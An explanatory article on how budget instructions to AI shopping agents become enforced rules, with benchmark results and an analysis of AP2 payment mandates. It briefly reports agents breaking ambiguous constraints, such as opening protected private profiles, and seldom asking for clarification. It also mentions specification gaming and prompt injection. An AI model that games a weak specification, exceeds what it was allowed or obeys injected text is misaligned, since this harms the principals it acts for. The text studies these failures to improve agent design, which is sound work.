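# How instructions to AI agents change meaning when they become formal constraints

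## From a spoken instruction to an enforced rule

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching shops, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments. People tell agents what to do in ordinary language, but the payment services and access controls around an agent check rules in a fixed form, such as "amount at most 500". The person's words therefore have to be converted into such rules before a payment is made, and some of their meaning can be lost. Every component may then apply its rule correctly while the system as a whole does something the person never allowed.

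A person furnishing a spare room tells a shopping assistant to buy a desk and a chair for no more than $500 in all. The assistant is the agent, and the person is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Giving the assistant the task and permission to spend is delegation. If the assistant hands the search for a chair to another program, that program is a sub-agent. The $500 limit is an instruction when the person states it and a constraint when it is a rule in the payment service. Some writers use "principal" more broadly than this example requires. Anthropic counts itself, the operators who build on its Claude models and the end users as Claude's principals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) includes even sub-agents and the tools they call.

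The $500 passes through several levels before any money moves. It begins as words, which the assistant turns into a plan, perhaps to buy a desk from one shop and a chair from another. A mandate, a signed digital record of what the agent may buy or pay, carries the permission to the shops and the bank. Finally, an enforcement point, the component that checks proposed actions against a constraint, allows or refuses each payment. Surapani and colleagues put this check where the agent calls an outside tool, since that is when a plan starts to affect the world.

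An instruction can go wrong at every step on the way to becoming an enforced rule. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) identifies the step from the recorded mandate to the agent's own intentions as one of the first places where delegation can fail, because the agent may misunderstand what the principal meant and then act on that misunderstanding. Careful wording only partly helps, since ordinary requests leave out so much. "Handle my travel", an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and leaves open whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects models working as agents to fill in such details themselves. The principal could in theory write the formal rule instead, but formal languages require expert knowledge, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and having a language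 model translate the request leaves a gap in meaning that nobody has closed.

### What the principal accepts and what the system permits

Let A be the set of action sequences that the principal would accept, and C the set that the system permits. A translation error is a difference between A and C that remains even though each component correctly applies the rule it has. The error is over-permission when the system permits a sequence the principal would not accept (in C but outside A), and over-restriction when it blocks one the principal would accept (in A but outside C). The same rule can be over-permissive for some sequences and over-restrictive for others.

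Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same ideal for *Sapien*, a Google system that writes a new policy for each task from the user's prompt. In their view, an ideal policy allows every appropriate sequence of tool calls and denies all others. One of their examples is a request to refund the person who sent money last week. A plain list of permitted tools has to include the tool that sends money, which lets the agent send any amount to any account. Sapien's policies can refer to what the agent has already read, so they can restrict the refund to a sender and an amount from last week's transactions.

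Some of Sapien's policies were too strict. For example, one checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the prompt, when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in areas such as travel and banking, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer tasks than agents with no policy. That difference is modest, but over-restriction is easy to undercount because it can look like safety. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to secure a rental flat. The chain of authorization breaks between the assistant and the letting agency, which is a success by current security standards, but the user bears the financial loss.

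A and C contain sequences of actions because a principal often cannot judge an action in isolation. For example, buying a $300 chair is fine unless the agent has already bought a $300 desk.

### Why no cap on single payments can enforce "$500 in all"

Suppose the desk and the chair cost $300 each, for a total of $600, which exceeds the principal's limit of "$500 in all". Suppose also that the constraint at the enforcement point is "amount at most 500". The component correctly permits the desk because 300 is less than 500, then correctly permits the chair for the same reason. The principal asked for an aggregate limit, which applies to the sum of all spending under the task, but the system enforces a per-transaction limit, which applies to each payment separately. The constraint omits the words "in all", and that missing part of the meaning is the specification loss.

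For payments p₁, …, pₙ, the aggregate limit requires p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ 500, while the per-transaction limit requires only that each pᵢ ≤ 500. Leaving refunds aside, payments are never negative, so any payments that satisfy the aggregate limit also satisfy the per-transaction limit. The per-transaction limit therefore errs only by permitting too much, and the error grows quickly with the number of payments. For two payments, the pairs the system permits form a square with sides of 500, and the acceptable pairs fill the half of it below the line p₁ + p₂ = 500. The acceptable share falls to a sixth for three payments and is 1/n! for n payments.

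Lowering the cap looks like a repair, and for two payments a cap of $250 does prevent any overspending. It also causes new trouble:

| Payments | Total | Sum at most $500 | Each at most $500 | Each at most $250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, $150 | $450 | permitted | permitted | refused |
| $300, $300 | $600 | refused | permitted | refused |
| $250, $250, $250 | $750 | refused | permitted | permitted |

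The $250 cap blocks the purchase of a $300 desk and a $150 chair, which the principal would gladly have accepted, yet it allows three payments that total $750. Changing the figure doesn't fix both problems, because any cap above zero allows a total over $500 with enough payments, and any cap below $500 blocks a single purchase at exactly $500. This illustrates a general point in Tiffany and colleagues' paper, that the language used to write the rules limits how closely C can approach A.

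An aggregate limit needs a ledger, a running record of what the agent has spent or reserved. Peng and Wu (2026) compare a per-transfer rule with a budget rule in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. The per-transfer rule denies any transfer above 10 credits and needs only the information in the request. The budget rule adds the requested amount to everything the team has spent in the past 24 hours and compares the sum with the team's limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise separates rules that depend only on the current call from rules that depend on what came before it.

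Even a rule that caps the sum can let agents exceed the cap. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit at about the same time. Both requests are checked against a total of 9, so both pass, and the team ends the day at 11. Establishing C therefore requires knowing how the running system applies a rule, as well as reading its text. After reviewing 89 sources on authorization for agents, Surapani and colleagues list bounds on aggregates among the main remaining gaps.

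### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking whether the software obeys the constraint, and "validation" to mean checking whether the constraint expresses what the principal meant. Barry Boehm defined both terms for software in 1984, and lecture slides from UC Irvine summarize them as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" NASA's guidance for software engineers describes validation as making sure that someone has defined the right behaviours.

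Verification compares the software with the constraint and does not involve A, the set of things the principal would accept, so even a complete pass gives the owner no information about validation. Suppose two customers have the same assistant and the same rule, "amount at most 500" on every payment, but one meant $500 per item and the other meant $500 in all. Because the software is identical, every test or mathematical proof that it obeys the rule gives the same result for both customers, even though the rule is right for only one of them.

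Even stronger proofs cover only the properties that were specified. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, have proved mathematically that it behaves as specified, and they claim the highest level of assurance of any such kernel. But they acknowledge on their page about the proofs that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture. Sapien has a similar limit. If a user asks an agent to delete the wrong file, the deletion is what the prompt asked for, so Sapien has no basis for blocking it.

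Validation is harder because nobody has written A down. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a program specification is correct. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* goes further and calls it a category error to label an agent's match with its user's intent as verified, since intent has no formal definition and user feedback measures only what people tolerate. That seems too pessimistic for a budget, because a person who said "$500 in all" can tell at once that $600 is too much, if asked about that case.

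Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that works this way for code. It looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs, then shows the user the resulting examples to mark as right or wrong. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. In the furniture example, asking the user whether it is all right to spend $300 at one shop and $300 at another would show which of the two readings of the limit they meant.

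### Disobedience, attack and gaming

A $600 bill can have other causes, which need different fixes. One is disobedience, when the requirement reaches the agent intact but the agent doesn't follow it. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) measured a similar gap between understanding and execution, in which an agent interprets a requirement correctly but fails to follow it. Across seven language models, agents satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the directions tested. An enforcement point with the right rule helps with such an agent, but a better translation doesn't.

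The furniture purchase goes wrong with no outsider involved, but in a prompt injection attack, someone other than the principal supplies the instruction. Foster (2026) explains in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent interprets a web page with the same machinery it uses for its principal's requests, so text that an outsider plants on the page can redirect it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, lists being misled by such hidden instructions separately from mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood.

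This failure most closely resembles specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a gap in its stated goal to score well. Lahiri gives an example of such a gap in a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, so an agent rewarded for meeting it could return an empty list every time. The shopping assistant doesn't exploit a gap. It buys the desk and the chair it was meant to buy, and their ordinary prices take it over the limit. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a similar failure in robots, also without gaming, in which a planner satisfies every constraint it received but still violates the user's intent because the translation missed a safety requirement the user had left unstated.

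Economists came to study principals and agents through conflicts of interest. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defined the relationship as one party acting for another in some domain of decisions, and asked what fee would lead a self-interested agent to choose well for the principal. Ordering the right act doesn't work when monitoring the agent costs too much. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied the idea to shareholders and managers, and defined the cost of their diverging interests as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. Errors in translating an instruction into a rule can occur without a conflict of interest, and are closer to what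 economists study as incomplete contracts. But Jensen and Meckling did count budget restrictions among the ways a principal controls an agent, and a budget restriction can work on an AI agent in two different ways.

### A limit imposed from outside and a budget to reason about

Foster distinguishes limits from budgets. A limit is imposed from outside, and the program need not know about it. For example, an operating system may give a program a fixed amount of memory and shut it down if it takes more, whatever the program was trying to do. A budget is a constraint that the agent has to reason about while it plans, weighing what each purchase is worth against how much it leaves for other purchases.

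With a correct aggregate limit of $500 on the furniture task, the assistant buys the $300 desk, then tries to buy the $300 chair, and the enforcement point blocks the second purchase. Spending stays within the limit, but the principal has a desk, no chair and $200 left. An assistant that reasoned about the budget would have looked at both prices before buying either, then found a cheaper pair or asked for another $100.

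*APEX* (2026) tests an external spending policy on agents that pay for online services. The policy cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with payment without a policy, but the success rate was 52.8%, which the paper attributes to intentional blocking of requests that would have broken the budget. Blocking those requests is correct enforcement, but it doesn't help the principal decide which requests deserved the money.

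Foster wants agents to predict costs before incurring them and, when money runs short, to simplify the task or negotiate for more rather than just stop. But he would put the hard restriction in a small trusted mechanism outside the agent, because proving that an open-ended agent will never choose to overspend may be intractable. A sensible system then has both a cost-aware agent and an external limit, and the same short instruction has to provide the information for both. The external mechanism needs a figure and a rule for what counts towards it. The agent also needs to know whether the desk matters more than the chair, whether it should try to leave money unspent, and whether a total of $510 would justify a phone call.

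## "Around 300 yuan": what a budget phrase asks for

An agent told that "the budget is around 300 yuan" first has to work out what that means, because a payment rule needs exact limits and the phrase gives none. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had to set such limits in *ComboShoppingBench* to grade shopping agents. Their benchmark, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, contains 291 requests, such as equipping a new phone or ordering a meal for a group. The agent has to put together a basket of items that work together, choose coupons and keep to a budget.

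### How the benchmark builds a budget

Each budget starts from a basket that is known to work. An exploration agent finds this basket by searching a frozen catalogue of about 4.3 million ordinary products and 340,000 takeout and local-delivery items. A language model then designs five or six coupons, and a program computes p\*, the lowest amount a customer could pay for the basket. After that, a model writes the shopping request, with a budget derived from p\*. The agents under test never see the original basket and don't have to find it. Of the successful answers, 7.2% reproduced it exactly and a third had no item in common with it.

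The budget applies to the final payment, which is the price of the goods minus coupon discounts plus delivery fees. In one of the paper's examples, the goods cost 150 yuan. One coupon takes off 20, another takes 10% off the remaining 130, delivery adds 5, and the customer pays 122. So an agent can't check a budget just by adding up prices, or assume that adding an item raises the payment. With a coupon worth 20 yuan on orders of at least 120, a 115-yuan basket gets no discount, but adding a 6-yuan item brings the payment down to 101.

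The program puts an interval around p\*, extending 15% (and at least 5 yuan) to each side, and rounds the ends outward to natural-looking figures. For p\* = 298.14 the unrounded interval runs from 253.42 to 342.86, which becomes 250 to 350. The request then expresses the budget in one of three ways, which a hash function picks more or less as a die would:

| Wording | Budget in the request | Payments that pass | Tasks |
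|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | no more than 350 yuan | up to 350 | 100 |
| Approximate target | around 300 yuan | 250 to 350 | 88 |
| Explicit range | between 250 and 350 yuan | 250 to 350 | 103 |

Li and colleagues read "around 300 yuan" as setting a minimum as well as a maximum, because they treat an approximate budget as a tier of spending. They argue that a much cheaper basket implies a lower class of product, a smaller quantity or a less complete set. They based the width of this range on a survey in which 35 people gave the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" a stated amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above, and the benchmark uses 15% in both directions.

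### Encoding "around 300" as "at most 300"

If the principal meant 250 to 350 yuan, the constraint "at most 300" wrongly allows totals below 250 and excludes totals between 300 and 350. It can even exclude the basket that the budget came from, since a basket with p\* = 304 also produces the phrase "around 300".

A third possible reading is a ceiling that can be exceeded slightly. Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015), in *Natural language of uncertainty*, sketch a scheme for turning such phrases into intervals, in which "at most about 300" covers 0 to 350. Many people who say their budget is around 300 probably mean something like that.

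| Final payment | Band, 250 to 350 | At most 300 | At most 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 yuan | refused | permitted | permitted |
| 290 yuan | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 330 yuan | permitted | refused | permitted |
| 360 yuan | refused | refused | refused |

A lower edge is also awkward to enforce. If the agent pays 120 yuan to the first shop, the running total is below 250, but the agent is still shopping, so nothing has gone wrong. An enforcement point with a ledger can enforce the upper edge at every payment, but the agent has to account for the lower edge when it chooses what to buy.

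### What the agents did

Li and colleagues tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). Across all 22 configurations, the final payment met the budget in 85% of answers when the request gave an upper limit, 87% when it gave an explicit range, and only 49% when it gave an approximate target. Every model met the budget least often with approximate targets.

The intervals for explicit ranges and approximate targets are built the same way, and the choice of wording was effectively random. Coupon arithmetic and unavailable products should therefore cause about as much trouble in both groups, so most of the 38-point gap must come from the agents having to work out the ends of the interval themselves.

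When the agents missed an approximate target, they mostly went too low. Of all answers for these targets, 36% fell below the band and 49% fell inside it, so 85% were at or below its upper edge, the same share as for upper limits. The agents seem to have read "around 300" as a ceiling, as Li and colleagues also suggest.

The next table shows each model's budget compliance across all three wordings combined. Full success also requires suitable items, the best coupons for the basket, and a clear answer with accurate prices.

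| Model | Budget met, thinking | Budget met, no thinking | Full success, thinking | Full success, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 61.9% | 61.2% | 14.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 78.4% | 52.9% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3% | 82.8% | 50.2% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 82.5% | 49.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.5% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8% | 65.6% | 44.0% | 14.1% |
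| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.7% | 72.5% | 34.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 78.0% | 27.8% | 23.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.3% | 58.8% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 72.9% | 53.6% | 17.5% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 63.2% | 74.6% | 5.2% | 12.4% |

Some of these failures are arithmetic errors, which a clearer budget phrase wouldn't fix. Qwen3.6 met fewer budgets with thinking than without, and its calculator use dropped from 4.21 calls per task to 1.19. It was doing sums without the tool and getting them wrong.

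### Is the band the right reading?

The survey doesn't settle whether "around 300" has a lower limit, because it asked people for the lowest payment they would accept and so assumed there was one. Someone can deny that 240 is "about 300" and still be happy to pay 240. Each request also asks for the coupon combination that saves the most money, which suggests that the shopper wants to spend less. A separate judge already checks whether the basket contains the requested items in the requested quantities, so some baskets fail only because they are cheap.

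Whether "around 300 yuan" means a band or a soft ceiling depends on the purpose of the purchase. The benchmark includes gift sets, which suit the band because a basket at half the expected price could embarrass the giver. It also includes restocking of household consumables, which suits the soft ceiling because hardly anyone would complain about spending less. The 36% of answers below the band therefore partly reflect a disagreement about what the phrase means, so counting them all as translation errors would be a mistake.

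Even where a lower limit makes sense, its position is arbitrary. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, argue that no single fixed interval captures "around". If 87 people came to a party, "between 60 and 80" is strictly false, but "around 70" isn't clearly false. Unlike "between 60 and 80", "around 70" also conveys that numbers near 70 are likelier than numbers further away. Their examples are reports by a speaker who doesn't know the exact number, whereas a budget expresses a wish, so the theory may not fully apply. Still, it's odd that a payment of 250 yuan passes as fully as one of 300 while 249 fails.

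The benchmark's formula centres the band on the hidden p\* rather than on the figure the agent sees. With rounding, "around 300" always has a lower edge of 250, but its upper edge can be 340, 350 or 360, so two agents could receive the same phrase, spend the same 355 yuan and get different grades. The survey's medians would put the edges for 300 yuan at 249 and 339. A single percentage is crude in any case, since Ferson and colleagues found that the range people infer from such words depends on the number's size and roundness.

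Dropping "around" changes the request. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, report four experiments in which people recognised that speakers may use round numbers loosely, yet still read them as exact. Language models may interpret numbers differently from people. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) compared the two on stated prices for a kettle, a watch and a laptop, and found significant differences.

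### Each or all, firm or flexible, before or after tax, once or monthly

A budget phrase can be unclear even when its number is exact. "The four of us can spend 200 yuan on dinner" might allow a total of 200 yuan or 800. Linguists call a predicate distributive if it applies to each member of a group separately. In "the patients improved", adapted from an example in *Neither True nor False* (2026), each patient improved. A collective reading treats the group as a whole, so in "The boys ate a pizza", an example in *Intensional Anaphora* (2026), the boys shared one pizza. For the dinner, the distributive reading limits each person's bill to 200 yuan, and the collective reading limits the total to 200.

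Words like "a" and "every" cause a related problem called scope ambiguity. "A child climbed every tree" can mean that one child climbed all the trees or that a different child climbed each one, as *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) explains. Similarly, "a 100-yuan budget covers every shop" can mean one shared budget or a separate budget for each shop. English speakers generally prefer the reading that follows the word order, which here is the shared budget.

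Three more questions come up often:

- **Firm or flexible?** "Try to keep it to 300 yuan" probably allows a basket at 305, but "I have 300 yuan left on the card" doesn't.
- **With or without tax and delivery?** A $290 lamp fits a $300 budget until 8% sales tax brings the bill to $313.20. ComboShoppingBench avoids part of this problem by counting delivery fees in every budget.
- **Once or every month?** "Spend up to 100 yuan on cat food", said to an agent that reorders automatically, could mean 100 yuan in total or 1,200 a year.

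Together with "each or all", that makes four questions with two possible answers each, so one phrase can correspond to 16 different constraints before anyone decides what "around" means.

Experiments have tested language models on related questions. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* compares models' readings of scope with people's. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can recover the logical form of a sentence, and its test sentences include "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", which also has two scope readings. On plurals, *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) found that the overlap between two characters' roles affects how models divide probability between singular and plural pronouns. There seems to be no direct test of whether models read "200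 yuan for the four of us" as a shared total or an amount per person, although one would be easy to run.

### How rarely agents ask

An agent that sees several readings could ask which one is right. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do. They adapted 48 office and computing tasks and wrote each in seven versions. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in total. The complete version's rules applied to every run.

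In one task, the agent must find three meeting times for a customer review. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles, and the tool descriptions say that the profile exposes private information. The ambiguous version forbids only "clearly" secret material and describes the profile as a way to confirm the boundaries of the final submission. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and tells the agent to use any such material that looks useful.

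| Version of the task | Completed | Kept the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |

The agents can hardly be blamed for the 4.7%, since the request no longer included the rule and, in the meeting task, even encouraged them to break it. The ambiguous version is a fairer test, and there agents broke the intended constraints in more than half of the runs.

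The agents asked a question in 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9% with missing ones, compared with 31.8% when the goal was missing, probably because they can't work without a goal but can continue with an unclear limit. The ambiguity in a budget phrase looks harmless because the agent can always complete a purchase under some reading of it, and the person sees a finished job.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so the benefit of asking is an estimate. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This raised success by only 3.1 percentage points with ambiguous constraints and 3.2 with missing ones, because so few runs asked. Among the runs with ambiguous constraints that asked, success rose by about 54 points. These estimates are somewhat generous because they assume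 a complete answer and don't count any violation before the question.

Developers can evidently change how often a model asks for clarification by changing only the harness. When constraints were ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 29.2% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 1.4% of runs in each of the other three harnesses.

Earlier tests had similar results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing details. Telling a model to ask doesn't solve this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. They instead train the model, rewarding each question according to how much the user's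 reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability q, a wrong guess carries a penalty of D, and a question that settles the matter carries a penalty of c. Asking is worthwhile when qD > c. In a shopping test with simulated users, *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) sets the penalty at 2 for a question and 4 for a rejected purchase, so asking is worthwhile only if the guess is more likely wrong than right. If a phrase has only two possible readings, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so under these penalties asking is never better than guessing.

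Those values suit a shop where the user can refuse the purchase and send the agent back to look again. If the purchase is a non-refundable ticket and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 40, asking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 5%. For human agents, the law also addresses who bears the loss when an agent could have asked but didn't.

An agent often doesn't need to know exactly what a phrase means. A basket at 290 yuan is acceptable under all three readings of "around 300", so an agent that has found a good one can buy it without asking. At 330 yuan, the basket is acceptable under some readings but not others, so the meaning starts to matter. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues against choosing questions by how much information they yield, since a highly informative question may be irrelevant to the task. Its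 method, REVOIR, simulates the benefit of asking first and compares it with acting at once and perhaps being corrected later. It achieved more task success with fewer questions than the alternatives tested, which included prompting and fine-tuning. The method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

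Answering an agent's questions is a greater burden for some users than for others. In one experiment in *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.9% on task checkpoints when its instructions described a user sitting in a live session and waiting to help. When the instructions described a busy executive instead, its score fell to 56%, but the gain per question rose from 0.09% to 0.13%. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that several tasks may compete for one person's attention, so a question about the cat food can delay an answer about the flight.

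The answer is also more useful if the agent gets it before acting. Huang and colleagues advise developers to let agents ask before any action that depends on an unclear requirement, and advise users to state their constraints first, though they haven't tested either recommendation. In the furniture example, the agent should ask whether $500 is the total before it buys the $300 desk. If it asks afterwards and $500 is the total, the person can no longer have the $300 chair without returning the desk or raising the budget.

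## One $100 budget checked separately by two merchants

Suppose the agent does ask, the person answers that $100 is the total for everything, and the agent correctly records it as an aggregate limit rather than a cap on each payment. The person can still pay $120, because an aggregate limit works only if the component that checks it has a record of all earlier spending. In May 2026, a contributor to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) showed how this could happen with one budget and two shops.

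### Who checks what in AP2

AP2 is an open protocol for payments that AI agents make on people's behalf. Google announced it in September 2025. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops authentication standards, said it planned to write specifications for agent purchases that would draw on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard.

Version 0.2 divides the work among five roles:

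| Role | Job | Mandate it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | finds products, assembles the order and makes the purchase | none |
| Trusted surface | shows the principal the proposed mandates and obtains consent | none |
| Merchant | supplies the goods and the final bill | Checkout Mandate |
| Credential provider | holds the principal's payment details and releases them for a purchase | Payment Mandate |
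| Merchant payment processor | processes the payment for the merchant | Payment Mandate |

The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the Payment Mandate covers how much it pays, to whom, and from which account. If the payment uses a card network, the network also checks the Payment Mandate. One company can play several or all of these roles.

Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorizes one particular transaction, such as $60 to a named shop. A principal who is present approves it directly, while one who wants the agent to shop alone approves open mandates, which contain constraints and the agent's public key. One example in the AP2 documentation is a request to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 as soon as they become available. When the agent finds a purchase that meets the constraints, it writes closed mandates, signs them with its own key and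 presents them with the open ones.

The checks run in a fixed sequence after the merchant signs the order. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the closed mandate against every constraint in the open one and returns a payment token if it meets them all. The agent then sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the merchant, which checks the goods and starts the payment. Finally, the merchant's processor checks the Payment Mandates again. All of these checks must run in deterministic code. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the system as a possible attacker.

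### The rules for amounts, budgets and repeat purchases

AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification defines eight constraints, and three of them matter for "$100 in all":

| Constraint | Passes when | Needs a record of earlier payments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | the payment lies between the minimum and the maximum, in the right currency | no |
| Budget | this payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate is at most the maximum | yes, their total |
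| Agent recurrence | enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the maximum | yes, their dates and number |

An amount range of at most $100 limits each transaction separately, which is the weakness that let the shopping assistant spend $600 on furniture. The budget constraint is the correct translation of "in all". The open mandate contains the $100 limit and the closed mandate contains the new payment, but neither contains the earlier payments, so the verifier has to get those from a ledger. The specification also requires the verifier to add each payment it approves to the accumulated total.

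The budget constraint only makes sense together with agent recurrence, which lets the agent use the same mandate more than once, at frequencies ranging from "on demand" to once a year. In the specification's examples, an agent may pay monthly up to 12 times, and a separate budget limits total spending to $1,000. The AP2 documents are inconsistent about whether such figures are in dollars or cents.

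The recurrence check passes if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences", but the rule doesn't specify whether that count includes the payment under review. A maximum of 12 allows 12 payments if it does, and 13 if the count covers only earlier payments. Two verifiers could therefore both follow the text and give different answers. The budget rule has no step for subtracting a payment that fails after approval. If a shop turns out to have no stock, a ledger that follows the rule literally still counts the $60 as spent, and the agent may be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere.

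### Sixty dollars at each shop

The example from May is *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a short program and explanation submitted to AP2's public GitHub repository. An agent has a mandate with a $100 budget and buys something for $60 from merchant A. Merchant A's software looks up the mandate's earlier spending and finds none, so the payment is within the budget and passes. The agent then spends $60 at merchant B. Merchant B has never seen the mandate, so its own record also starts at zero, and this payment passes too, bringing the agent's total spending to $120.

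Unlike in the furniture example, the formal constraint correctly expresses the instruction, with "in all" written as a limit on total spending. Both merchants evaluate it correctly, but on incomplete data. Each adds up only its own sales, so the system actually enforces a limit of $100 per merchant. With ten merchants, the agent could spend $1,000.

Tests of either merchant's software would not find this error, because each program gives the right answer for the total it receives. But a total of zero can mean either that the agent has spent nothing anywhere or that it has spent nothing at that merchant. A missing payment makes the check easier to pass, whereas a missing currency code would make it fail.

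### A shared ledger that holds money

The proposed remedy in the GitHub example is a separate budget authority, with one ledger, that every merchant must consult before accepting a payment. The authority offers four operations. "Authorize" puts the amount on hold if enough of the budget remains. "Commit" turns the hold into spending once the payment has gone through. "Refund" releases the hold if the payment fails, and "query" returns the remaining budget.

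With two $60 purchases, the ledger changes as follows:

| Event | Operation | Spent | On hold | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal sets the budget | | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Merchant A requests $60 | authorize, granted | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Merchant B requests $60 | authorize, refused | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Merchant A's payment succeeds | commit | $60 | $0 | $40 |

If merchant A's payment fails instead, merchant A calls "refund", which makes all $100 available again, and merchant B can make a new request. This also fixes the missing subtraction in the budget rule, at least for failed payments.

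This keeps spending within the budget. Let S be the amount spent, H the amount on hold and x the amount of a new request. The authority grants the request only if S + H + x ≤ 100, and then adds x to H. A commit moves money from H to S without changing their sum, and a refund reduces H. Only "authorize" can increase S + H, and it never takes the sum above 100, so S can't exceed 100.

The argument assumes that the check and the hold are a single operation that nothing can interrupt. If they were separate, both merchants could see $100 available before either recorded its $60 hold, and the shared ledger would fail in the same way as the one in Peng and Wu's example. An agent can therefore use "Query" for planning, such as looking for a cheaper item when it knows it has $40 left, but a merchant must not treat the answer as permission to take the money.

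"Authorize" also takes an idempotency key, a label that lets the authority recognise a repeated request. If the authority grants A's hold but its reply gets lost, A will send the request again, and the authority can use the key to find and return the existing hold. Without the key, it would treat the repeat as a new request for $60. A's existing hold leaves only $40, so the authority would refuse the request and block A's sale.

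The example runs as a single program with a simulated authority, so it avoids most of the difficulties of a real deployment. If a merchant's system crashes after getting a hold, someone has to release the $60. Giving holds an expiry time solves that, but if a hold expires while the payment is still in progress, merchant B can claim the money and both payments can go through. "Commit" takes no amount, so a merchant that held $60 and then finds that delivery costs another $5 needs a second hold. "Refund" covers only payments that fail, so if a customer returns the goods a week later, the money is still recorded as spent in the ledger.

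### When the gap opens

Version 0.2 assigns the budget check to the credential provider, the network and the payment processor, which receive the budget in the Payment Mandate, whereas the GitHub example has merchants check it. In version 0.2, merchants check the Checkout Mandate, whose two standard constraints limit which shops the agent may use and which items it may buy.

If both payments go through one credential provider, that provider can track the total spent. It approves the first $60 and records it. A second $60 payment would bring the total to $120, which is over the $100 budget, so the provider refuses to issue a token and the agent can't pay merchant B. This works even if the merchants don't know about each other and merchant B's processor has no record of the first purchase, because a payment has to pass every check.

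So the overspending depends on how a particular system is set up:

| Arrangement | Earlier spending known at the second check | Second $60 |
|---|---|---|
| One credential provider with one ledger | $60 | refused |
| Two providers, and a network that records both payments | $60 | refused |
| Two providers with separate ledgers and no shared network | $0 | approved |
| Each merchant acts as its own credential provider | $0 | approved |
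| One provider, two simultaneous requests, check and record separate | $0 | approved |
| One provider, two open mandates with $100 each | $0 under the second mandate | approved |

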